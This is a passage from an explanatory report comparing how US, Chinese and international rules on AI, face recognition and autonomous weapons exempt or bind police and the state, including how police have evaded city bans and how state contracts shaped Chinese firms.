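The talks under the conventional weapons convention are best placed to produce binding rules, because that treaty already includes the US, China and Russia, and states have added protocols to it before. A formal group of experts has met since 2017, but it works by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others accept. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree a binding treaty by 2026. Any new protocol will take effect only after enough states ratify it.

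In 2023, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly endorsed a compromise proposed by a group of European states. The compromise would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and allow those with some autonomous functions under conditions such as appropriate human control. The Assembly also suggested a non-binding code of conduct until states agree a treaty. It regards the conventional weapons convention as the right forum for negotiating rules on these weapons, so its objection to leaving defence out of the AI convention was about human rights safeguards.

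The General Assembly can act without consensus but cannot bind states on such matters. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, and the US voted in favour. A year later the US and Russia voted against a further resolution. The summits have also lost support. About 60 countries endorsed the text of the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but neither the US nor China endorsed the A Coruña text.

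### What the US and China said about human control

The United States and China, the two countries with the most influence over military AI, have discussed it directly. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, as Catherine Thorbecke reported the following month in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account of the meeting was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

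The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

If Bessent described it correctly, the understanding is much broader than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", because an officer who approves a list of targets without examining it is still involved in the decision. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken the understanding, and neither has agreed to let anyone check compliance. It is a political commitment at most, so for now a soldier using AI in either army is bound by the laws of war and his own country's rules.

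## Whom US state laws bind and how police have got around them

The United States has no general AI law, and Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025) described face recognition as unregulated at the federal level. Most limits on American police therefore come from states and cities. Unlike the EU's AI law, these laws rarely exclude national security by name. The exemption usually comes from how a law defines who must comply. A duty may apply to companies but not public bodies, or a ban may apply to a city's police but not to others who could run searches for them.

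### Whom the Texas act binds

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149), which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses several such definitions.

| Clause | Whom it binds | Effect on police |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Government agencies and health care providers | Applies, with no exemption for criminal investigations |
| Inciting self-harm, violence or crime | Everyone | Applies if the incitement is intentional |
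| Social scoring | Governmental entities | Applies |
| Identifying people from biometric data or gathered images | Governmental entities | Applies only if the gathering infringes an existing right |
| Impairing constitutional rights | Everyone | Applies only if that is the system's "sole intent" |
| Unlawful discrimination | Everyone, with easier terms for banks and insurers | Applies only if the discrimination is intentional |
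| Child abuse material and sexual deepfakes | Everyone | Applies, with no exception for investigators |

The disclosure clause is stricter than its EU counterpart, which exempts systems authorised by law to fight crime. A Texas police force whose chatbot posed as a teenager to catch an abuser would appear to break the Texas clause. The force could reply that it does not "make available" a decoy to consumers, and a court might well agree, but the act has no exemption that would settle the question.

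The social scoring ban reverses the usual pattern of exemptions by binding government but not business. A city police force may not rate residents by their friends and late rent payments and then stop the low scorers more often, but a data broker may build the same ratings and sell them to landlords. If the police buy and use the broker's ratings, they break the ban but the broker does not. The definition of "governmental entity" also leaves out public universities and hospital districts, so a public university's campus police may use such ratings.

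The Texas clause on biometric identification covers very little. Its definition of biometric data excludes photographs, video and any data generated from them, which nearly all police face recognition relies on. The clause still covers gathering images from the internet or other public sources to identify someone without consent, but only where the gathering would already infringe a right under the constitution or another law.

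Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and must give the offender 60 days to fix the violation before suing. This is awkward when the offender is a state agency, because the attorney general also defends state agencies in court.

### The security exemption in the Texas consent law

HB 149 also amended an older statute, which since 2009 has required anyone who captures a face scan, fingerprint or voiceprint for a commercial purpose to inform the person and get their consent. A company holding such a record could give it to the police for law enforcement only in response to a warrant, unless another statute allowed the disclosure.

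Under the Texas Legislature's amended *Business and Commerce Code*, no part of the section now applies to developing or deploying AI to prevent or detect fraud, harassment or "any other illegal activity", or to investigate and prosecute the people responsible. A supermarket chain can now scan every customer's face for known shoplifters without asking anyone's permission.

The exemption may also have weakened the warrant rule in the same section. If the supermarket hands its face records to a detective, it can argue that the section does not apply to its system. The better counter-argument is that the exemption covers "development or deployment" of an AI system, and giving stored records to the police is neither. Until a court decides, the police have a plausible way to get face records without the warrant they would have needed in 2025.

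The Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025) argues for the change. The old law did not define "commercial purpose", and after the attorney general sued Google and Meta under it, some suppliers kept security products out of Texas. The association, which represents those suppliers, also notes that the state's 2023 privacy act already had a similar exemption. Asking a burglar for consent to scan his face is unworkable, but legislators could have solved that problem by exempting security cameras from the consent rule and leaving the warrant rule unchanged.

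### What changed between the bills and the act

Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed HB 1709, the first version of Texas's AI law, in December 2024. In March 2025 he replaced it with HB 149, which legislators amended further before passing.

| Subject | HB 1709, December 2024 | HB 149 as filed, March 2025 | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone, with no need to show harm | Banned for government, if the score led to all three listed harms and served to "constrain civil liberties" | Banned for government except universities and hospital districts, if any one of three harms may result |
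| Identifying people with a system built on gathered images | Banned for everyone | Banned for government if it would "infringe, constrain, or otherwise chill" a right | Banned for government if the gathering would infringe a right |
| AI in sentencing, parole and release decisions | High-risk, with yearly impact assessments | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Appeal against an AI decision | Yes | Yes, if it harmed health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights | No |

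The March bill made the biggest cut. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) describes it as removing many of the duties on private developers and users, and Biometric Update's *Texas charts independent path on AI regulation, awaits governor's okay* attributes the narrowing to months of negotiation and industry lobbying. The lobbying seems to have been mostly about business, but police benefited too, because HB 1709 would have stopped anyone from identifying people with face databases built from internet images, of the kind Clearview AI sells to police forces.

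Later amendments strengthened the social scoring ban by dropping the "civil liberties" condition and requiring one harm instead of three, but weakened the identification clause by deleting "chill". That word would have covered scanning a demonstration, which may frighten people into staying at home without infringing anyone's rights in a way a court would recognise. The first bill also changed the consent law much less than the final one did. It exempted the training of AI systems and did not mention security or police work.

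### Contractors in Illinois and banks in Colorado

Illinois has the best-known biometric law in the United States because people can sue under it. Companies must get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. The law covers only private entities, which it defines to exclude state and local agencies and the courts.

Section 25(e) also exempts a contractor of a state agency or local government "when working for" that body. Perkins Coie's *BIPA's Government Contractor Exemption* explains how an appellate court interpreted those words in April 2026. Tiara Thomas had sued her former employer, the disability services organisation Cornerstone, over the fingerprint system it used to record working hours. Cornerstone, which got between 60% and 73% of its revenue from a state department, argued that its government contract exempted it.

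The court held that a contractor can use the exemption even if it also has private customers, but only for conduct within the scope of the government contract. Otherwise any company could escape the law by signing one small contract with a town council. The EU treats dual-use systems similarly, in that whether the AI Act applies depends on each use and not on the company.

A face recognition firm that scans a crowd for the Chicago police is probably exempt while it does so, but it must get consent when it scans shoppers for a department store. A firm that collected faces before it had any government contract would have trouble claiming the exemption for that collection. The clause does not mention federal agencies, so a company working for the immigration service would have to look for a defence in federal law.

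Police in Colorado do not need an exemption because the state's AI law does not cover their work. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but Elon Musk's AI company, x.AI, challenged it, and a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). After months of legal and political pressure, the governor signed a replacement on 14 May (Holland & Knight, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*).

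Colorado's replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, gives people notice and a chance of human review when AI materially influences an important decision about them. It covers decisions in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits, but not arrests, searches or sentencing.

The law's security exemptions mostly help companies. They exclude technologies for cybersecurity, fraud prevention and controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. If a bank's software wrongly flagged a customer as a possible financier of terrorism and the bank closed her account, she would normally be entitled to an explanation and to ask for a human to reconsider, because finance is a covered area. The exclusion removes both rights in a kind of case where mistakes are hard to discover.

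The exemption for sanctions compliance is better drafted because it covers face recognition only when the sole purpose is to confirm a person's identity. A bank may check that a customer matches her passport, but it cannot use the exemption to search for her face in a crowd.

Colorado regulates police face recognition in a separate law, and attempts to go further failed in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* lists three bills that would have restricted police access to identifying data, including one on stored number plate records. Legislators postponed all three indefinitely.

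### Police face recognition laws, from weak to strict

By the end of 2024, fifteen states had laws limiting how police use face recognition, up from twelve in 2022 (Laperruque, 2025, *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*). Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* also gives a figure of fifteen. Michigan Public's figure of 23 states counts laws against the mass scraping of biometric data, which mainly concern technology companies.

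In August 2024, the ACLU of Maryland counted more than twenty jurisdictions with bans on police use, including San Francisco, Austin and the state of Vermont. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that no state or locality had a comprehensive set of laws on police AI.

| State | Main limits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, New Hampshire | No face recognition with body cameras | Images from any other source |
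| Virginia | Accuracy testing; no arrest on a match alone | Broad use without a judge |
| Maryland | Listed serious crimes only; defendants must learn of the search | Searches without a warrant |
| Montana | Warrant, serious crimes only, notice to defendants | Searches for witnesses and victims, and emergencies |
| Utah | Warrant, serious crimes only | Schools, airports, courthouses and some threats of violence |

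Virginia barred local police from using face recognition in 2021. Within about a year, legislators had replaced the ban with what Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* called subjective guidelines allowing broad police use. While the replacement was still a bill, Biometric Update's *The tide on face biometric bans is turning and keeps turning* reported that it would prohibit police from using a match as probable cause for a warrant and require that federal testers find the software at least 98% accurate.

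The 98% figure may mean that the software finds the right person in 98 of 100 searches when his photograph is in the database. If so, it does not cover searches for people whose photographs are not there, when the software may return the most similar stranger. A detective with a picture of an unknown burglar does not know whether the burglar's photograph is in the database.

Maryland's 2024 law allows police to use face recognition only for listed crimes and requires prosecutors to tell defendants when police have used it. Disclosure helps enforce the list, because a defence lawyer who knows about a search can object that the offence was not on it. In New Jersey, an appeals court required disclosure in 2023, holding that defendants need the information to challenge the evidence. Laperruque explains that disclosure matters because the software usually returns a list of candidates, and police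 may have edited a poor image before searching with it.

Montana (2023) and Utah (2024) were the first states to require a warrant for police face recognition searches. Laperruque, who works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that this hinders police little, because their most useful search starts from a picture of someone committing a crime, which is usually enough to satisfy a judge. Police could not get a warrant without a crime, so they could not lawfully use the software to list everyone at a protest or a mosque. His argument is convincing for ordinary investigations. Montana requires a judge's approval for the first identification of an unknown suspect, a search that the EU exempts from this requirement.

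Both laws have weak points. In Montana, police can also get a warrant to identify a witness, and Laperruque warns that they could use a single assault at a large march as a pretext to identify dozens of marchers as possible witnesses. Utah waives the warrant at several kinds of public building, and wherever officers have documented a "reasonable articulable suspicion" that a specific person threatens a violent felony. That seems to permit live scanning of a crowd without a judge's approval. The EU allows this only in an emergency, and police must request approval within 24 hours.

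### Getting another agency to search

Police can avoid a ban on face recognition by asking someone else to use it. In January 2021 The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, reviewed 17 local bans and restrictions and found that several still let officers obtain results through other agencies. Pittsburgh's ban, for example, did not cover systems that other police bodies shared with the city, so city officers could still use a state network with a face search tool.

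A rule that a department may not "use" face recognition controls who operates the software, but a suspect is affected by who receives his name. Boston's ordinance came closer to closing this gap. Officials there may use evidence that face recognition produced in a specific investigation, provided they did not request it, so they can act on an unsolicited tip but cannot ask for a search.

Legislators sometimes deliberately let police get searches through another agency. Massachusetts banned public agencies from using facial recognition but exempted the Registry of Motor Vehicles, which has a photograph of every licensed driver. The Montana Legislature's *Other States on Facial Recognition* notes that police may ask the registry to run searches for them. This at least puts all requests through one office, which can count them.

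The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that officers in Austin and San Francisco had got around their cities' bans by asking other agencies to run searches. Police in Leander, a smaller Texas city, had run at least 13 searches for Austin officers since Austin's 2020 ban. One officer replied "That's him!" to a set of pictures, and prosecutors later charged the man with assault. San Francisco police had asked other agencies for at least five searches since 2019, none of which produced a match. Both figures are minimums, because reporters could count only the requests that left a record.

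San Francisco's problem was different from Pittsburgh's. Its ordinance forbids city departments to use face recognition software or to obtain information from it. The police department accepted that its officers had broken the ordinance, but the city imposed no penalty. The ordinance was well worded, but nobody outside the police was checking whether officers obeyed it.

Austin's ban may no longer have legal force. HB 149 overrides any city ordinance, resolution or rule "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems", which covers police face recognition. The city can argue that it is only managing its own staff. According to The Austin Chronicle, it responded to the act by writing internal standards for its AI, which it can enforce as an employer. A later police chief or city manager could relax these standards much more easily than an ordinance could be changed.

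### The private cameras in New Orleans

A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition to search for specific suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send a picture to a state centre, where trained examiners ran the search, and the department had to report its use of the technology to the city council.

Meanwhile a local non-profit, Project NOLA, ran a network of cameras in the city, more than 200 of them with face recognition. From early 2023 the software compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent alerts straight to officers' phones. The Washington Post revealed the practice in May 2025, reporting that the cameras had contributed to at least 34 arrests. None of those arrests appeared in the reports to the council. The police superintendent had stopped the automatic alerts a few weeks earlier while she reviewed whether they were lawful.

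The council wrote its rules for an officer who has a photograph and wants a name. A private network that sends police an alert with the name already supplied bypasses the examiners, the restriction to violent crime and the request that would have left a record. The ordinance also relied on the police to report themselves, so the council could not know about the alerts until journalists found out. Civil liberties groups said the alerts broke the ordinance, and they were probably right.

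The EU's rules might not have prevented this. The AI Act's ban on live identification would cover a network that police commissioned, but a non-profit that chose its own targets and sent alerts to the police unasked could claim to be acting for itself, much like an intelligence service that passes on a tip. EU data protection law would then be the main obstacle, and Louisiana has no equivalent.

### Why state law stops at federal agencies

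Montana's warrant rule does not apply to a federal immigration officer who photographs a driver there and runs the picture through a face recognition app. The US constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and the Supreme Court has long inferred that states may not regulate the federal government's operations without the consent of Congress. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) it held that a state could not require a federal postal driver to have a state driving licence.

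EPIC (2026), a privacy group, reported that the two main immigration enforcement agencies had used face recognition over the previous year to identify people and check their citizenship. It also reported that one of them, ICE, keeps the data for 15 years and does not let people refuse to be scanned. Three senators and a House member proposed a ban, which only Congress can enact.

Montana could still forbid its police to run searches for federal agents, because under *Printz v. United States* (1997) the federal government cannot order state officers to carry out a federal programme. States can also restrict companies' sales of data. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) describes a Maryland rule, in force since July, that limits certain sales of data to government units involved in civil immigration enforcement. Such a rule is open to challenge if it treats federal buyers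 worse than others, because the Supreme Court struck down a Washington state law in 2022 for singling out the federal government and its contractors.

A local detective may also get a result from a federal agency that did not need a warrant to produce it. A state law that does not cover receiving a result cannot prevent this, and The Markup found the same gap in city bans.

### National security systems and federal pre-emption

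A separate April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies can waive these requirements, and nobody can sue to enforce them. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems.

Congress has defined "national security system" in a law on information security. The definition covers systems, whether run by an agency or a contractor, whose function involves intelligence, codebreaking related to national security, command of military forces or equipment that is part of a weapon. It also covers systems that handle classified information and systems critical to military or intelligence missions, except those used for routine administration such as payroll. An intelligence agency's software for finding foreign spies is therefore exempt from the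 budget office's rules, while a face recognition app for ordinary deportation cases would normally have to follow them.

This exemption depends on a system's purpose, while the EU's depends on each use. A US agency can decide once, when it classifies the system, whether the exemption applies, and that decision does not automatically change if someone uses the software for police work. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a separate framework for AI in national security systems, which prohibited some uses and required extra checks on others. A president can change the framework without Congress because it is presidential policy, not a statute.

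The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing certain state AI laws but dropped it at the last minute, according to the Security Industry Association. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order with the same aim. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, notes that the order does not itself pre-empt any state law, and that a White House framework of March 2026 asks Congress to create a federal standard. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* calls Colorado's act a prime target of the federal effort.

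State laws on police use of face recognition are less exposed to federal preemption than state laws that bind companies. The executive order told officials to exclude state governments' own purchase and use of AI from the federal law they were to propose, and a warrant rule for state police governs the state's own use. The exclusion does not protect limits on suppliers. If Congress adopted a standard along these lines, Montana could probably keep its rules on when detectives may run a face search, but Illinois might lose the power to regulate companies' collection of face data.

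## What China's rules ask of companies and of the state

In early November 2026 China still had no general AI law. On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). For now, police AI falls mainly under rules on personal data, cameras and face recognition. Unlike many American statutes, which exclude the police by defining who must comply, most of these rules cover state bodies as well as companies. But they defer to other statutes that give the police wide powers.

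### Whom each rule binds

| Rule | Whom it binds | How it treats state bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, 2021 | Anyone handling data in mainland China | Binds them, but leaves military data to separate rules |
| Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | Anyone who decides why and how to handle personal data | Binds them, with more room to act without consent or notice |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Providers of services to the public | Does not cover purely internal use, by the state or anyone else |
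| Public camera regulations, 2025 | Government departments and operators of public places | Binds them, and lets them retrieve footage for law enforcement |
| Face recognition measures, 2025 | Anyone who processes faces with the technology, except for research and algorithm training | Binds them, but other laws can override several duties |
| Consumer camera labels, 2026 | Makers of internet-connected cameras | Excludes cameras for public safety and law enforcement |

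Only the camera labels exclude police equipment by name, as ChinaTechNews' *China Tightens Privacy Controls on Smart Cameras with Surveillance State Security Labels* (2026) explains. This does little harm, because the labels are meant to help buyers compare the security of consumer cameras.

The military exemption is more important. The Data Security Law leaves the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, to write the rules for protecting military data. This has a similar effect to the EU's defence exclusion, but China's exemption depends on the kind of data rather than the purpose of the system.

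China's generative AI measures took effect on 15 August 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must keep the chatbot's answers within official content rules, and must pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Neither duty applies to a police force that uses the same model to summarise case files, or to a bank that uses it internally, so the exemption is not limited to the state.

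The legislature also amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to mention AI. The draft amendment supported research on algorithms and called for better ethical standards and risk monitoring, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, but its AI article sets goals for the government and does not limit what the police may do.

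### How the data law defers to police powers

The Personal Information Protection Law, in the translation DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), applies to state organs expressly. It then adjusts their duties:

- They do not need consent when they handle data to fulfil a statutory duty.
- They need not tell the person if another law requires secrecy, or if notice would "impede State organs’ fulfillment of their statutory duties and responsibilities".
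- In those same cases, the person loses the right to see and copy the data.
- They must keep to the powers and procedures in other laws, and may not go beyond what their duties require.

The last of these duties is a real limit, but only as strict as the police statutes behind it. China's Criminal Procedure Law lets police use covert measures such as telephone interception in serious cases after "strict" approval. Under the police ministry's rules, the head of a police force at city level or above gives that approval, not a judge. It lasts three months, and the police can extend it by three months at a time. Running face recognition on ordinary public cameras may not count as a covert measure, in which case the police would not need even this internal approval.

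Companies face much harsher penalties than state organs. In serious cases, a regulator can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual revenue. When a state organ breaks the law, its superiors or the data protection authorities order it to correct the problem, and the responsible officials face discipline.

The police also regulate the companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (translated by CSET, 2025) with the approval of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Both bodies may inspect how an organisation uses the technology. The ministry has since widened its powers to inspect companies, as *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports. Since 1 October 2026, its officers have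 been able to check data processors and software sellers as well as internet providers, and the checks can cover the safety of algorithms. Companies must also keep the capacity to assist the police.

In principle, the internet regulator could inspect the police, since the face recognition measures do not exempt them. But the regulator shares supervision with the police, and both answer to the same party leadership.

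### Scanning faces in a railway station

Only the government and the station's operator may install cameras in the public areas of a large Chinese railway station, according to the regulations summarised and reproduced in *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (Zhang, 2025). If a bakery in the station puts a camera in the main hall to recognise known shoplifters, the police will order it to remove the camera and delete the footage. If it refuses, they can confiscate the equipment and fine it up to 20,000 yuan (about $2,760).

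The bakery has a better case inside its own shop, because it is responsible for security there. The camera "must be necessary to maintain public security", and the bakery must put up a sign announcing it. The bakery may not use the faces for anything else, such as greeting regular customers by name, unless each person separately consents. It must assess the effect on privacy beforehand and file its system with the internet regulator once it has stored 100,000 people's faces.

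A customer can sue a business that uses face recognition unlawfully. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court told judges to treat such use in business premises and public places, including stations, as an infringement of personal rights. The year before, a court in Hangzhou ordered a safari park to delete the face data of Guo Bing, a season-ticket holder, and pay him 1,038 yuan.

Suppose the police want to find a suspected pickpocket in the same station. The operator already has cameras, because the regulations make it responsible for installing them. It has told the police how many there are and where, and it must keep the footage for at least 30 days. The police may retrieve the footage to enforce the law, within their statutory powers and no further than necessary. These rules do not limit them to serious offences or a set number of hours, and do not require a court's permission.

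The operator must log who retrieved footage and why, which could later help an investigator find an officer who was tracking his former wife. But the regulations give passengers no right to see the log. If a passenger asks the police whether they scanned her, they can refuse to answer on the ground that it would impede their work. Chinese courts hear some lawsuits against the police, such as those over fines, but not suits over acts of criminal investigation.

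| | Shop in China | Police in China | Police in the EU, scanning live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Public security, or anything the person separately consents to | Public security, within police powers | Three aims, including suspects of listed serious offences |
| Approval of the scan | None | None from a court or independent body under these rules | A court or independent authority, with a request within 24 hours in an emergency |
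| Records | Impact assessment; filing at 100,000 faces | The same duties on paper; the operator's log of retrieved footage | Impact assessment; registration; notice of each use to two regulators |
| Public information | A sign and details of the processing | A sign; details may stay secret | Yearly figures on authorisations |
| Person's remedy | Complaint or lawsuit | Complaint, mostly to the police or their superiors | Regulator, national courts and the European Court of Human Rights |

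The filing rule would matter if the police followed it. Its text has no exception for other laws, so a police database of more than 100,000 faces should be on file with the internet regulator. The regulator does not have to publish these filings, so outsiders cannot check whether any police force has complied.

At many stations, ticket gates compare a passenger's face only with the photograph on their identity card. The face recognition measures entitle passengers to another reasonable way through, unless a different national rule provides otherwise.

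### Whether China exempts the state and Europe does not

China's data law covers state organs by name and has no general exclusion for national security, while the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation both have one. The common belief that China exempts the state from its rules on AI and personal data while Europe binds it is therefore wrong as a description of the laws. For example, a Chinese intelligence officer has a duty under the data law not to collect more than her task requires. Her French counterpart has no duties under the AI Act and is bound instead by French law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

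The two systems also share weaknesses. Both leave the armed forces to other rules, let the police withhold information from the people they scan, and rely on words such as "necessary" that the police are the first to interpret. Neither requires the police to publish where they scanned.

The claim is much more accurate about what can happen to a passenger. In the EU, someone outside the police must approve a live scan, and a judge independent of the government can later rule it unlawful. In China the police need no such approval, and the Communist Party leads the courts and directs the police. This difference matters more than the wording of any exemption, because a duty to do only what is necessary protects people if an independent body can decide that something was unnecessary.

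Europe's advantage over China is smaller in some areas, such as secret intelligence work and, until 2030, many police searches of recorded images. Hungary's law on face recognition for petty offences shows that an EU government may give its police a power that would be useful to police in China, but Hungarians can challenge the law before a court that their government does not control.

Mainland China's face recognition rules do not apply in Hong Kong, where police switched on face recognition across their SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026. *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the police promise to delete personal data within six months and to have officers review every result. The mainland camera regulations require footage to be kept for at least 30 days but set no fixed maximum. The Hong Kong limits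 are more precise, but the police announced them as their own policy and also listed national security and public order among the network's purposes.

### How Chinese officials, scholars and foreign critics see the rules

When the Chinese government published the camera regulations in February 2025, it said they would better protect personal privacy while safeguarding public security. The regulations treat hidden cameras and leaked footage as the main dangers. They forbid cameras in hotel rooms, dormitories and changing rooms, and punish offenders. The police ministry wrote the first draft in 2016. According to Sixth Tone's *China unveils first draft law on public video surveillance*, that draft also covered footage that law enforcement recorded.

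In the official view, other parts of the state can supervise the police adequately. The regulations let anyone report an officer who abuses the system, and require the officer's superiors to act. Procurators, the state's prosecutors, can sue over data violations that affect many people. The legislature passed a law on such public-interest litigation on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Procurators might in theory use these powers against unlawful police scanning, but they have little reason to, because they also prosecute the cases that the police bring them.

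In 2019, when Beijing's underground planned to use face recognition to sort passengers for security checks, Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University, publicly asked who would set the criteria and why nobody had consulted the public. Scholars are also trying to influence the future AI law. One group's draft, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), begins by listing its aims, with promoting innovation and the healthy development of the industry ahead of national security. Zhejiang University published another draft in October 2026. The government has not said whether its own law will limit the police.

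Critics abroad generally welcome the limits on companies but object that the exceptions for state organs are too broad. Their strongest evidence comes from Xinjiang, where China detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app and found that a central system flagged residents for lawful behaviour, such as using unusually large amounts of electricity. This shows what the police could do when nobody outside the state could stop them, and the data law has not added an outside check. The flagging happened before the law existed, so it is not evidence that the law has failed.

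### China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons

China supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it has defined them so that the ban would cover almost nothing. It proposed the definition at UN talks in 2018, and China (2022) used it to separate "unacceptable" weapons, which states should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least these features:

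1. It carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
2. It operates with an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process".
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities.

The *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, explains that China presented the features as a package, so a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all of them. *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the definition "somewhat narrow", but it is narrower than that phrase suggests.

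A drone that circles over a battlefield for hours, looks for radar stations and attacks one without human approval is lethal and, after launch, acts without human intervention. But it does not count as unacceptable, and so falls outside the ban, if its operator can call it back, if it attacks only radars, or if its software stays the same during the flight.

The fourth feature weakens the ban further, because the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. Militaries also have little reason to want a weapon that nobody can stop and that might attack their own troops. Canada also questioned the emphasis on lethality, which could leave room for autonomous weapons designed to injure. China limited the ban further in 2018, when it said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development.

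China can reply that it would also regulate the weapons it calls acceptable, which must always remain under human control. Dividing weapons into those to ban and those to regulate is common in these talks, and military powers are more likely to agree to a narrow ban. But China's definition leaves a large gap between the two groups. A drone that chooses its own targets would fall outside the ban if a person launches it and can recall it, and regulators would have to decide whether that person really controls it. China's call for human control after the November 2026 summit raises the same question.

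China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons "irreplaceable" for dealing with indiscriminate weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, after Russia objected. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names the United States among the opponents. Governments will instead try to draft an instrument that may not be binding. They will again work by consensus, so China could block any definition broader than its own.

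## How exemptions affect what is built

Chinese police buy face recognition from private firms that also sell it to shops and banks. Suppliers elsewhere do the same, so a law that exempts the police may change products that many other people use. This could happen in four ways. If the state may buy systems that others may not, it becomes an important customer, and its money and data influence what firms develop. Engineers can design a product to fall just outside the wording of a ban. A supplier can build one version for exempt customers and another for everyone else. Agencies that buy in secret can order features that outsiders never see. Economists have tested the effect of state demand carefully, but the evidence for the other three consists mostly of single cases and predictions.

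### What police contracts did for Chinese firms

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied whether a face recognition firm makes more products for private customers after working for the Chinese police. A police contract could reduce this commercial work by taking up engineers' time, or increase it by giving the firm access to street video, which is excellent training data.

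The economists identified 7,837 Chinese firms in the industry and matched them with a government database of almost three million contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 1,100 had won at least one contract. To measure output, they counted the programs each firm registered with the industry ministry and trained a text classifier to sort these into software for government, for commercial customers or for general use.

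The economists focused on firms whose first contract came from a public security agency, because the police probably choose better firms and comparing firms with and without police contracts would therefore mislead. The economists called a contract data-rich, meaning it was likely to come with more video, if the local area had bought more high-resolution cameras per head than the median when the agency awarded it. They called it data-scarce if the area had bought fewer. They then compared how much each group's output grew after the contract.

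Three years later, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial programs than they would have with data-scarce contracts, an increase of 20.2% on their output before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more government programs, an increase of 51.9%. The margin of error is wide, and the true figure for commercial software could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 2.9.

This is good evidence that the data-rich contracts caused the gap. The two groups had been growing at the same pace before the contracts, and the gap remained when the economists allowed for contract value, city wealth, and the firm's age and funding. It also remained when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most. But the police did not award contracts at random. Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and better funded, and something the economists could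 not observe may have helped them around the time they won. The economists also counted cameras, not the footage that firms received, and their classifier identified a program's intended customer correctly only 72% of the time.

They are less certain why the effect occurs. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang called it "our speculation" that firms reuse the same algorithm for several customers. For example, software that tracks a suspect across street cameras needs few changes to track a shopper between aisles. Their paper offers some support for this. Firms with data-rich contracts also wrote more software for storing and managing data, but that extra skill did not explain their commercial growth, so the data and the algorithms are the likelier cause.

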